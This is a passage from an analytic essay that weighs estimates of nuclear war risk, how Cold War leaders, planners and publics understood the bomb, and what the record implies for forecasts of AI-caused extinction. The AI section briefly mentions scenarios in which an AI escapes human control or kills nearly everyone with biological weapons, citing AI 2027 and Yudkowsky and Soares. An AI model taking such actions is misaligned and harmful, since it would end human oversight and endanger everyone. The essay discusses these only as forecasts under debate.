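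Hellman tried this for nuclear war in 2008, using only crises over Cuba. His course handout, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), divides the path to full-scale war into an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. He found three possible starting events in fifty years, or 6 percent a year. These were the American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three had led to a major crisis. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he put the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use each year. Hellman's estimate for full-scale war by this one route was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

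The weak point is the step from crisis to nuclear use, since it has never happened. Even Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how likely it was in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, while Douglas Dillon remembered no real risk at all. Hellman's suggestions for filling such gaps are rather crude. During a stand-off with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it could start a world war. Hellman takes 50 percent as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, because one of the two thought the risk worth taking. He reasons similarly about the officers of the submarine B-59, although witnesses gave conflicting accounts of what happened aboard.

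He has since used a simpler method. He thinks an annual risk of 10 percent must be too high, because the world would hardly have survived sixty-six years of it. He thinks 0.1 percent must be too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a catastrophe became likely. He expects roughly fifteen crises like the Cuban one in that time, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore puts the risk on the order of 1 percent a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

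Hellman's upper limit is sound and rests only on the years without nuclear war. His lower limit depends entirely on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was. If such crises were the only danger and came once every sixty-six years, a risk of 0.1 percent a year would give each one about a 7 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Kennedy would have thought that too low, and Bundy far too high. On the same assumptions, a risk of 1 percent a year would mean that each crisis had about a two in three chance of ending in nuclear war, which is more than even Kennedy feared. Hellman's 1 percent therefore requires a lot of additional danger from smaller crises and accidents, which he thinks exists but hasn't measured. His method supports a figure somewhere between a tenth of a percent and a few percent a year better than it supports 1 percent in particular.

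In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used better data to estimate something narrower, the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook a false alarm for an attack. American records for 1977 to 1983 list between 43 and 255 alarms a year that needed a first look, and either none or two a year that reached the next stage, where commanders assess the threat. No American alarm is known to have reached the last stage, where the president decides whether to launch. The alarm over a Norwegian rocket in 1995 reached the equivalent stage in Russia. The model also accounts for crises, when officers would accept weaker evidence of an attack.

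In their main version, the average estimate is 2 percent a year and the median is 0.9 percent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The ranges matter more than these averages and medians. In the main version, 90 percent of the results lie between 0.02 and 7 percent a year, so the top is 350 times the bottom.

This model has the advantage of counting near misses, so nobody has to judge how close Petrov or Yeltsin came. But the most dangerous steps have never failed, so there are no failures to count. For these steps, Barrett and colleagues use the same assumption as Laplace, that every probability was equally plausible to start with. Under that assumption, after a single case in which a leader declined to launch, the chance that the next leader will launch is still one in three. That seems a little high given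 Yeltsin's caution. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption probably makes some of the probabilities too high, and that the model may still understate the total because it leaves out other ways to fail. The model also treats most of its inputs as unrelated, although fear could affect several of them at once.

In their model, the risk depends partly on what the two countries do. If both credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

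Two of the same researchers later took on the whole problem and declined to give a number. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out fourteen ways a nuclear war could start and matched them to sixty historical incidents, from false alarms to proxy wars. Estimating a probability from these would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war. They note that experts disagree about this, citing the Chatham House report and Tertrais, and conclude that any figure would involve a lot of guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Declining to give one is honest, but policymakers will have some figure in mind anyway.

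### What experts and forecasters say

The other way to estimate the probability is to ask people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind. The researchers asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent. If the risk is the same every year for twenty years, that is about 0.26 percent a year for the experts, 0.05 percent for the superforecasters and 0.5 percent for the public.

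All three are well below Hellman's 1 percent. Part of the difference comes from the question, since a nuclear war could kill fewer than 10 million people. But Hellman's estimate is for major nuclear war, which would surely kill more, so most of his disagreement with the experts looks real.

The people surveyed could weigh near misses however they liked, and they don't seem to have given them much weight. The more worried ones pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of the bomb, new military technology and the decay of arms control. The less worried ones pointed to the long success of deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most nuclear states. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but that an accidental nuclear explosion would leave it unchanged. Hellman would surely count such an accident as a near miss.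 The median participant's view, which locates the danger in political conflict, is closer to Mueller's than to Sagan's.

Earlier surveys covered different events, so their results are not directly comparable. Williams and colleagues report that in 1997 eleven nuclear experts gave a median chance of 29 percent that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, or about 0.7 percent a year. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security experts, whose median estimate was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred in that time, which was the more likely outcome under a 20 percent forecast. But most of Lugar's respondents were thinking of terrorists, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the design of the questionnaire raised the estimates. In a 2022 tournament, twelve specialists gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population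 by at least a tenth by 2100, and 88 superforecasters gave 4 percent.

The superforecasters' record gives limited reason to side with them, because it comes from questions that were settled much sooner, and no one has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. The experts know more about the weapons, but people who spend their careers on a danger may also overrate it.

The years since 1945 without a nuclear catastrophe can't settle whether the superforecasters' or the experts' estimate is more accurate. The chance of getting this far without one would have been 96 percent at the superforecasters' yearly figure and 81 percent at the experts'. The record therefore favours the superforecasters by about 1.2 to 1. It would take roughly 1,450 years without a nuclear catastrophe to favour them by 20 to 1.

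## What leaders, planners and publics understood

Decades without nuclear war are weak evidence of what anybody understood, much weaker than what people wrote and did when they had to think about the bomb. We now have a lot of this better evidence about American presidents, because archives have released minutes, diaries and war studies that were secret when Anders wrote. He thought presidents grasped the danger no better than miners did. If he was right, the presidents' fear should have been too weak to change what they did.

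### Eisenhower

According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, an official named Roy Snapp brought Dwight Eisenhower a top secret letter at a golf club in Georgia a week after Eisenhower won the 1952 election. The United States had just tested its first full-scale hydrogen device, which was about five hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the island used for the test was gone. Eisenhower paused over this. He saw no need "to build enough destructive power to destroy everything", and he worried that some junior officer might decide to use such weapons like any others. In his inaugural address that January, he said science seemed ready to give people "the power to erase human life from this planet".

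Eisenhower had put Anders's subject into words three years before Anders published, though that doesn't show he grasped it. On 1 June 1953 he watched a long colour film of the test with his cabinet and military chiefs. He evidently thought it was worth seeing, because the next day he discussed how to cut the technical secrets so that more people could see it. Yet by the end of that year he had approved the policy that made nuclear weapons as available as other munitions.

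When he did picture an attack, he seems to have thought as an administrator. *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary (Hagerty)* records him asking whether anyone could imagine what an atomic bomb would do to New York or Detroit. He answered that the police and fire brigades could not cope with the panic, so the country needed disciplined reserves to keep order.

From 1957 to 1963 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret body, gave the president a yearly estimate of what a war with the Soviet Union would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarizes its work. In November 1958 Eisenhower heard that a Soviet attack would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans. American retaliation would kill 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month, about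 one in five of their population. Eisenhower thought this was roughly the right amount of destruction and opposed going further, because there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure.

A man who puts the human limit somewhere above 196 million deaths can't be picturing them. He is a very good example of Anders's point that people can calculate more deaths than they can feel.

But Eisenhower's secretary recorded a different mood in her diary. During the Berlin crisis that began the same month, he remarked that you might as well "go out and shoot everyone you see and then shoot yourself". She thought this remarkably depressed for him, but added that the mood did not last and that routine went on much as usual, with a delegation of investment bankers to greet. Ira Chernus, a scholar of religion who has written three books on Eisenhower, quotes the diary in *The Real Eisenhower*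 (Common Dreams, 2008).

Chernus accepts that such private anxiety may have been genuine, but he thinks Eisenhower planned to fight a nuclear war and win it. Eisenhower told foreign leaders that he would "rather be atomized than communized", expected to strike first if a Soviet attack looked imminent, and approved most of the weapons the Pentagon proposed. Chernus chooses quotations that support his attack on Eisenhower's reputation as a man of peace. Some of them could also be bluff, since a leader who wants to deter an enemy has to sound ready to fight. But bluffing doesn't explain what Eisenhower told his own National Security Council, because Soviet leaders weren't supposed to hear it. Preferring death to communism is a judgement about what is worth dying for, not a sign of blindness, but the problem is that Eisenhower was prepared to make that judgement for everyone else.

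### Kennedy and Khrushchev

Kennedy had his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during another crisis over Berlin. Its staff estimated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, and that American retaliation would kill 143 million people in the Soviet Union and China within a month. It may have been after this briefing that Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race."

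About two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the subcommittee produced a more encouraging report. It had studied two hypothetical wars, one started by a Soviet first strike and the other by an American one, and concluded that "the net balance" would favour the United States in both. If Kennedy had thought about war as his planners did, this would have been a reason to push harder over Cuba, but he settled.

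Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the Cuban missile crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that he had worried most that Moscow might misjudge American determination, since he didn't suppose any sane man would choose war in the nuclear age. Two days later Khrushchev accused him of leading the world towards the "abyss" of nuclear war.

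In *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) wrote on 26 October that he had taken part in two wars and knew that a war ends only when it "has rolled through cities and villages, everywhere sowing death and destruction". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder he and Kennedy pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until nobody could untie it and somebody had to cut it. He said it was "not for me to explain to you" what that would mean, because Kennedy understood it perfectly well.

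Anders might have pointed out that Khrushchev stops short of describing nuclear war itself. The wars he remembered were conventional, which fits Mueller's view that leaders needed only to remember 1945. Khrushchev was also bargaining, and in the same letter he assured Kennedy that the missiles he had sent to Cuba were purely defensive. The letter on its own is therefore rather weak evidence of what he felt.

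Khrushchev's conduct is stronger evidence. In the letter he offered to send no more arms to Cuba if Kennedy would promise not to invade, and within two days they had a settlement. On 28 October Kennedy replied that both had been aware of approaching a point where "events could have become unmanageable" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Kennedy also asked for a great effort towards a nuclear test ban, and their governments signed one the following year.

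Both men wrote more about losing control than about the dead. They seem to have imagined how a war would start more fully than what it would destroy, and this was enough to make them stop. Anders thought inhibitions were weakest when the deed was largest, but theirs grew stronger as nuclear war came closer. His view of knowledge holds up better, since Kennedy had known the casualty estimates for fifteen months and they had not kept him out of the confrontation.

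### Reagan and a television film

On 10 October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that the ABC network was to broadcast in November. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that the film, in which Lawrence, Kansas, is "wiped out", was powerfully done and "left me greatly depressed". He added that ABC had not sold any of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why.

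Reagan had been president for almost three years when he saw *The Day After*, and he almost certainly knew already that nuclear war would be terrible. Yet the film's depiction of what happened to one town in Kansas depressed him. His reaction supports Anders's view that people can take in only a few deaths at a time, but it also suggests a way around the problem, since a film can make a few deaths stand for the rest. *The Day After* was a fairly good example of what Anders called a moral stretching exercise.

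Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie* argues that Reagan took the film as support for his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. Somebody who believes that strength prevents war will want more of it after seeing what a war would look like. The same horror can make one person join a protest and another order more missiles, whereas Anders seems to have assumed that anyone who really felt the danger would turn against the bomb. Reagan did sign an arms treaty with Gorbachev four years after the film, but nobody can say how much the film had to do with it.

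Anders's universal claim therefore fails for leaders. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened enough to change course, and Eisenhower and Reagan were at least frightened. But none of them was frightened all the time, and Eisenhower's case shows how much a president could approve between periods of fear.

### What the planners counted

The people who worked on nuclear war every day look much worse in the archives. In 1956 an official panel studied how Americans would respond to a massive nuclear attack. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report to the President and the National Security Council* (1956), the panel believed that about 50 million casualties "might well result in national disintegration" unless the government prepared people far better. Two years later the Net Evaluation Subcommittee expected 50 million *deaths* but still judged the survival of the United States as a nation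 "highly probable", as the Center for Public Integrity's *Briefing the president but keeping the public in the dark* (2014) reports.

The subcommittee could be so cheerful because its job was to compare the two sides. The United States might lose nearly a third of its people, but the Soviet Union would lose more than half. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who sums up the idea as "who dies a little bit less than the other guy". The planners also used the word "bonus" for useful destruction they hadn't planned, such as blast and heat reaching people who lived near a military target.

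In response to the 1958 estimates, Eisenhower asked which targets an American attack should hit to best deter the Soviet Union. General Thomas Hickey and his staff answered with a study of several hundred pages that compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on an "optimum mix" of both. They preferred the mix, which would cause casualties among more than 35 percent of the Soviet population and 15 percent of the Chinese, and leave the United States in a position to "prevail". The study led to the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the unified American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in late 1960.

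Planners also wanted a 90 percent probability of achieving the intended damage to each target, a precaution that increased the number of weapons required. Hickey's staff put the chance that a weapon would reach its target at between 75 and 90 percent. At the lower figure, and assuming that any weapon that arrives destroys the target, one weapon falls short of the standard. Two weapons have a 1 − 0.25² chance of success, or about 94 percent, so the planner assigns two. Usually both would arrive, and the people nearby would be exposed to the blast and fallout of both. The extra deaths would result from a percentage in a planning document, without anyone having to decide that more people should die.

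This is very close to Anders's account of large organisations, in which nobody answers for the result. Eisenhower even spared the planners from considering the full result. According to Chernus, as the damage estimates rose he told officials planning for life after a war to keep their assumptions within limits that allowed "feasible planning" and to describe "a realm in which humans can operate". This was partly sensible, since nobody can plan for a country that no longer exists. But a government that assumes only manageable damage will always conclude that it can cope.

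Some insiders saw the problem. Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning at the State Department, questioned whether the 1958 attack was moral and whether it destroyed more than it needed to. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the 90 percent standard led to "overkill". In 1963, when the subcommittee's staff studied how to end a nuclear war on acceptable terms, Colonel William Smith warned that some readers might think the staff had made "the unreal seem possible".

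The subcommittee became less confident. Its 1963 report concluded that neither side could emerge from a full nuclear exchange without very severe damage, even if the United States struck first, and Kennedy called the situation a "nuclear stalemate". So the planners did learn, but only once the Soviet Union had enough missiles. They learned that the United States could no longer come out ahead, whereas every report had already estimated enormous numbers of deaths on the other side.

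They had also exaggerated the threat. In their imagined war of 1961, Soviet missiles delivered 234 warheads to the United States, but the Soviet Union turned out to have about ten missiles that could reach it. People who can't grasp what a bomb does may still imagine an enemy arsenal far larger than the real one.

### Fire and smoke

Planners overlooked the mass fires that nuclear explosions predictably start, which can be far more destructive than the blast. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) examines how this happened. As the National Security Archive summarises her argument, Air Force planners worked within a "blast damage frame", a way of defining the problem that kept their attention on blast. This habit began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced it. Secrecy then kept outsiders from correcting it.

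Eden's case is evidence of a kind of blindness, but the reverse of the kind Anders described. He thought people could calculate more than they could picture, whereas these specialists, who had studied the ruins, left out of their calculations something a layman could picture, which was fire. An ordinary person who had seen photographs of Hiroshima might have asked about it, and even Anders's blur of smoke, blood and rubble suggests it.

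In 1958 the subcommittee expected fires from the Soviet attack to burn 169,000 square miles of the United States, an area larger than California, but it apparently didn't ask where the smoke would go. In the early 1980s scientists began to warn that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the war, an effect they called nuclear winter. Its severity is still disputed. But if the scientists are even partly right, governments had spent decades planning a war without knowing about what might be its largest effect.

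This weakens Anders's premise that people knew what a nuclear war would bring and failed only to grasp it, because in 1956 nobody knew. Even a planner who could respond emotionally to every death in the estimates would have had the wrong number, and only better physics could have corrected it.

Planners are the group that best fits Anders's diagnosis. They could spend years planning the deaths of a hundred million people and call some of those deaths a bonus. But an organisation that measures blast and requires 90 percent certainty will produce much the same plan whether or not its staff can imagine the result. Showing that the Promethean gap caused these plans would require finding planners who pictured the result and then planned differently. Smith and Kistiakowsky come closest, but they mostly objected from outside the planning staff.

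### What the public could know

American officials worked to keep the public from knowing what the bomb would do. The government kept the subcommittee's estimates secret for more than fifty years. Kennedy ordered the people at his 1961 briefing not to reveal even its subject, and after word got out anyway, he cut the next year's audience from 44 to 11.

Early in 1953, a State Department panel under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave Eisenhower a report on the nuclear arms race. According to Hewlett and Holl, the panel argued that few people even inside the government understood the arms race, because the weapons were so dangerous that men hesitated to think hard about them. The panel thought Americans were in more danger from complacency than from hysteria. This is very nearly Anders's diagnosis, and insiders made it three years before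 his essay. But they blamed secrecy as well as reluctance, and their remedy was to tell people the facts.

Oppenheimer's experience gave some reason to think that better information would make a difference, which Anders denied. Oppenheimer had discussed the secret facts, though only with people who had security clearances, and he wrote that he had never done so with a responsible group that did not leave with "a great sense of anxiety and somberness".

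The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, objected that candour would frighten the public. Eisenhower liked the idea of candour but also valued secrecy, and in May 1953 he decided that officials should speak publicly only of "atomic" weapons, not thermonuclear ones. Both sides assumed that the public could be frightened. If they were right, some of the calm that Anders observed was the result of government policy.

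The government also wanted people to imagine nuclear war in a particular way. Americans at home had seen no bombing in the Second World War and had fought it "on imagination alone", a phrase quoted in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993). Within months of victory, civil defence strategists were planning how to mobilise civilians for the next war.

Secrecy was never complete, though. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee spent five days publicly asking government experts what 263 nuclear bombs would do to American cities and bases. Time's *The Atom* reported their estimates, beginning with 23 million Americans killed, and criticized the country for doing "perilously little hard thinking" about such an attack. From then on, anyone who bought a news magazine could know roughly what to expect. So ignorance, a good explanation for the calm of the early 1950s, explains later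 calm less well.

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982) gave a different explanation for why hundreds of millions of people acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence and did nothing about it. He called a nuclear holocaust "an action that we can perform but cannot quite conceive", which could pass for a definition of the Promethean gap, but he put more weight on avoidance. Because the catastrophe lies in the future, people can choose whether to think about it. Facing it makes them feel sick and they feel well again when they stop, so most of them put it out of mind. Schell thought this avoidance was itself a kind of sickness, but he wanted to treat it with respect because it came partly from a love of life.

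People behave just as calmly whether they are avoiding a danger or blind to it, but to avoid it they must first have glimpsed it. If Schell was right, people's capacity to feel is less of a problem than Anders feared, and much depends on whether anything makes them face the danger.

In the early 1980s, Schell saw the first signs that public opinion was "stirring awake" in Europe and the United States. He set out to describe the effects of a full-scale nuclear war in detail, because he thought people might escape such a war only by imagining it. Anders had been asking people to imagine it since 1956. About 100 million people in the United States chose to watch *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, according to the notes to Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day.

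People can watch a film without grasping the end of humanity, and opinion surveys can't settle how deeply people felt. The surveys do show that many people believed in the danger, including the West Germans who rejected nuclear arms in the late 1950s and the Americans in Williams and colleagues' survey, who thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as the experts did. People who believe this and go to work as usual might be blind in Anders's sense. They might also have noticed that they can do little about it, which is close to his own point about people who have no say.

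"Blindness" is too simple a description of how publics responded. They knew less than Anders assumed, partly because officials withheld information. Many preferred not to think about what they did know, but a great many did think about it when a book or film made that easier.

### Understanding that comes and goes

The evidence does not fit very well with either Anders's account, in which people never grasp the danger, or the restraint reading, in which leaders understood it well enough to keep the peace. Eisenhower's despair in 1958 lasted about a day at most. Kennedy was appalled in July 1961, confronted the Soviet Union in October 1962, and was frightened into a settlement within a week. *The Day After* left Reagan greatly depressed in October 1983, and on the afternoon of its broadcast that November he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood*. Public alarm rose in the late 1950s, faded, rose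 again in the early 1980s, and then faded for about thirty years.

Schell's account of avoidance would explain this pattern. If thinking about nuclear war is voluntary and unpleasant, people will do it when a crisis, a briefing or a film forces them to and stop when they can, but they will really understand it while they are thinking about it. Anders noticed part of this when he complained that people slide from "not yet" to "never", but he treated the slide as proof that they had never properly understood.

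A pattern of this sort is easy to find after the fact, because almost any history has some alarm in it and some calm. If the pattern is real, though, the safeguards should mostly date from the frightened periods and the recklessness from the calm ones. The hotline and the test ban treaty fit, since they came soon after the Cuban missile crisis. The long series of arms treaties that began in 1972 fits less well, because no comparable scare came just before it. Pakistan's incursion at Kargil also fits less well, because it came only a year after the country's nuclear tests had alarmed the world.

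If understanding does come in episodes, leaders may be most careful when they most need to be, because a crisis that could lead to nuclear war also frightens them. This would help to explain why the people with the final decision in the near misses so often hesitated. But they inherited arrangements that others had made in calmer times, such as the number of bombs per target and the torpedoes already at sea, and some of those arrangements could have taken the decision away from them. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes documents on "pre-delegated" use, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons in an emergency. A commander with that authority could have fired without consulting the president, so the president's fear might not have prevented a launch.

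## What each reading implies for forecasts of extinction by AI

Anders never put a number on the end of humanity, but people who worry about AI often do. Their forecasts, often called p(doom), give a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI has never caused an extinction, so people who want to judge these forecasts look for precedents. One is the decades without nuclear war, and its implications for AI depend on why there has been no such war.

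### The forecasts and the dispute of September 2026

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The same paper reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median between 40 and 60 percent, though people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave the same outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The median was therefore at least twice that of the 2023 survey, though different people may have answered.

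Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy) and over 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky) down to 20 percent (Yoshua Bengio), 10 to 20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) and, for some experts, practically zero. According to the paper, many of these estimates have no timeframe, and the experts mean different things by "doom". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, but such an outcome need not kill everyone.

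In September 2026 these figures reached a much larger public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 150 million views, that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warning, and that a Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

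Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that no established field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, so a percentage from a senior researcher sounds more expert than it is. Wright's (2026) title, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, makes a similar complaint. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also complained that no data supported the figure, but she changed Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade" to 2030, which makes the forecast sound much more alarming than it was. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that even Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

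The critics are right that these numbers are guesses. But a guess can be too low as easily as too high, so the lack of data doesn't justify assuming that the true risk is small.

### If restraint prevented nuclear war

On the restraint reading, nuclear warnings described what would happen if nobody acted, and people acted. A forecast about AI then depends on how likely extinction is if people do little to prevent it, and how likely they are to do more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20 percent if people do little and 2 percent if they respond well. Someone who gives even odds of a good response should forecast 11 percent. If the nuclear record raises his confidence in a good response to 70 percent, his forecast falls to 7.4 percent. The 20 percent stays the same, because the history of the bomb isn't evidence of how dangerous AI would be if nobody restrained it.

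Some of the most alarming statements about AI have this conditional form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the alignment researchers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anybody uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes them as saying that "its creation can still be prevented". If so, Yudkowsky's figure of over 95 percent must include a pessimistic forecast about politics, unless he means it only for a world that builds superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, likewise said publicly in September that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

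*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and argues that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Anyone who accepts this can't estimate how likely extinction is without estimating how likely such a treaty is. A single p(doom) figure hides the second estimate. Two people may both say 10 percent, one because they think AI is very dangerous but expect governments to stop it in time, and the other because they expect governments to do nothing but think AI is fairly safe anyway.

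The 7.4 percent forecast is low because people are expected to be alarmed and to act. If they read it and relax, the forecast is no longer correct. So on this reading, nuclear restraint is a reason for hope about AI, but not a reason to worry less.

### If the warnings were overstated

If experts exaggerated the danger of nuclear war for decades, as the overstatement reading holds, people should discount what experts say about AI.

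The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) comes close to this in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one version of the forecast, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker pairs it with Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about nuclear holocaust, from which he takes his title. Readers will probably infer that fears of AI doom will one day look as dated as the song.

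But the song isn't much of an argument, and Pinker has better ones. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), he accepted that the dangers of AI are real and suggested that doomerism might be counterproductive. He also argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing until it becomes omniscience, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems, bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. If he is right, AI is less dangerous than Alexander thinks, regardless of what happened in the Cold War.

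Several critics of AI alarm don't think the nuclear danger was overstated. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, lists nuclear war among the "more pressing matters" that talk of extinction by AI could distract people from. Harford puts nuclear war first in his list of neglected risks. They may well be right about priorities, but someone who cites nuclear war as a serious danger can't also cite it as a false alarm.

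A worked example shows how much the nuclear record should move someone who does accept the overstatement reading. Suppose he thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if expert alarms of this kind are reliable, and a 1 percent chance if they are overstated. He gives the two possibilities equal weight, so his forecast is 5.5 percent. He also thinks that reliable nuclear warnings would have meant a risk of 1 percent a year, and overstated ones 0.1 percent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are then about 2.1 times as likely if the warnings were overstated. His confidence that such alarms are overstated should rise from 50 to about 68 percent, and his new forecast is:

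0.32 × 10% + 0.68 × 1% = 3.9%

That is a real reduction, but few people could stop worrying because of it. It also assumes that reliability carries over fully, so that if physicists and strategists exaggerated the risk of nuclear war, AI researchers must be exaggerating too. They are mostly different people with different evidence. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the two sets of warnings are either both reliable or both exaggerated, and the nuclear record is otherwise no evidence about AI, the forecast falls only from 5.5 to 4.7 percent. Even proof that the nuclear warnings were overstated would lower it only to 3.25 percent.

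The result also depends on which nuclear warning he has in mind. If a reliable warning had meant 5 percent a year, the years without nuclear war would favour, by 59 to 1, the view that the warning was overstated, and with full carry-over his forecast would fall to little more than 1 percent. So the record is a fairly good reason to discount people who talk about AI as C. P. Snow talked about the bomb, with certainty and a date ten years off. But it is a poor reason to discount Hubinger, because a 10 percent chance within ten years is about 1 percent a year, which the nuclear record can't rule out even for nuclear war.

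The decades without nuclear war don't seem to have led professional forecasters to discount the risk of extinction by AI. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports an earlier forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI before 2100 and a 0.074 percent chance of extinction by nuclear weapons. AI experts gave 3 percent for AI, and nuclear experts gave 0.55 percent for nuclear weapons. In both comparisons, the estimate for AI was about five times the estimate for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the low nuclear figures don't mean that the respondents dismissed warnings of one. But the superforecasters knew that decades had passed without nuclear war and still thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

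### The argument from failed predictions

People unfamiliar with Mueller make a simpler version of the same argument. They argue that because the many past prophecies of the end of the world were all wrong, the latest ones are probably wrong too.

UnHerd more usefully asks why Bertrand Russell's forecast was wrong. It first suggests that God might not be finished with us, a possibility Russell couldn't consider because he didn't believe in God. It also suggests the enduring power of conservatism. The explanation matters a good deal for forecasts about AI. Providence would presumably protect people from computers as well as bombs, but if Russell was wrong because each side feared the other's missiles, we can infer very little from his mistake about a danger that doesn't involve missiles.

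The argument also depends on who compiles the list. Mueller chose warnings that had failed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares collect disasters that people had refused to believe could happen, such as the *Titanic* and Chernobyl. A reader of their list would conclude that warnings are usually right. To find out how often warnings come true, someone would have to record many of them in advance and check the outcomes later.

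Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reviews Pinker's record since 2019 and finds that he repeatedly doubted the next generation of language models would be much more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at sums as easy as two trophies plus one. GPT-4 could do them, and Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander has clearly been the better forecaster of capabilities. But someone can be right that AI will become very powerful and wrong that it will kill everybody, so this record supports only part of his case.

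A more basic problem is that nobody would be left to list a correct prediction of human extinction. If prophets predicted extinction in each of a thousand worlds and were right in half of them, the survivors in the other half would have lists containing only failed predictions. A surviving world's list would look the same if the prophets had been right in all 999 others.

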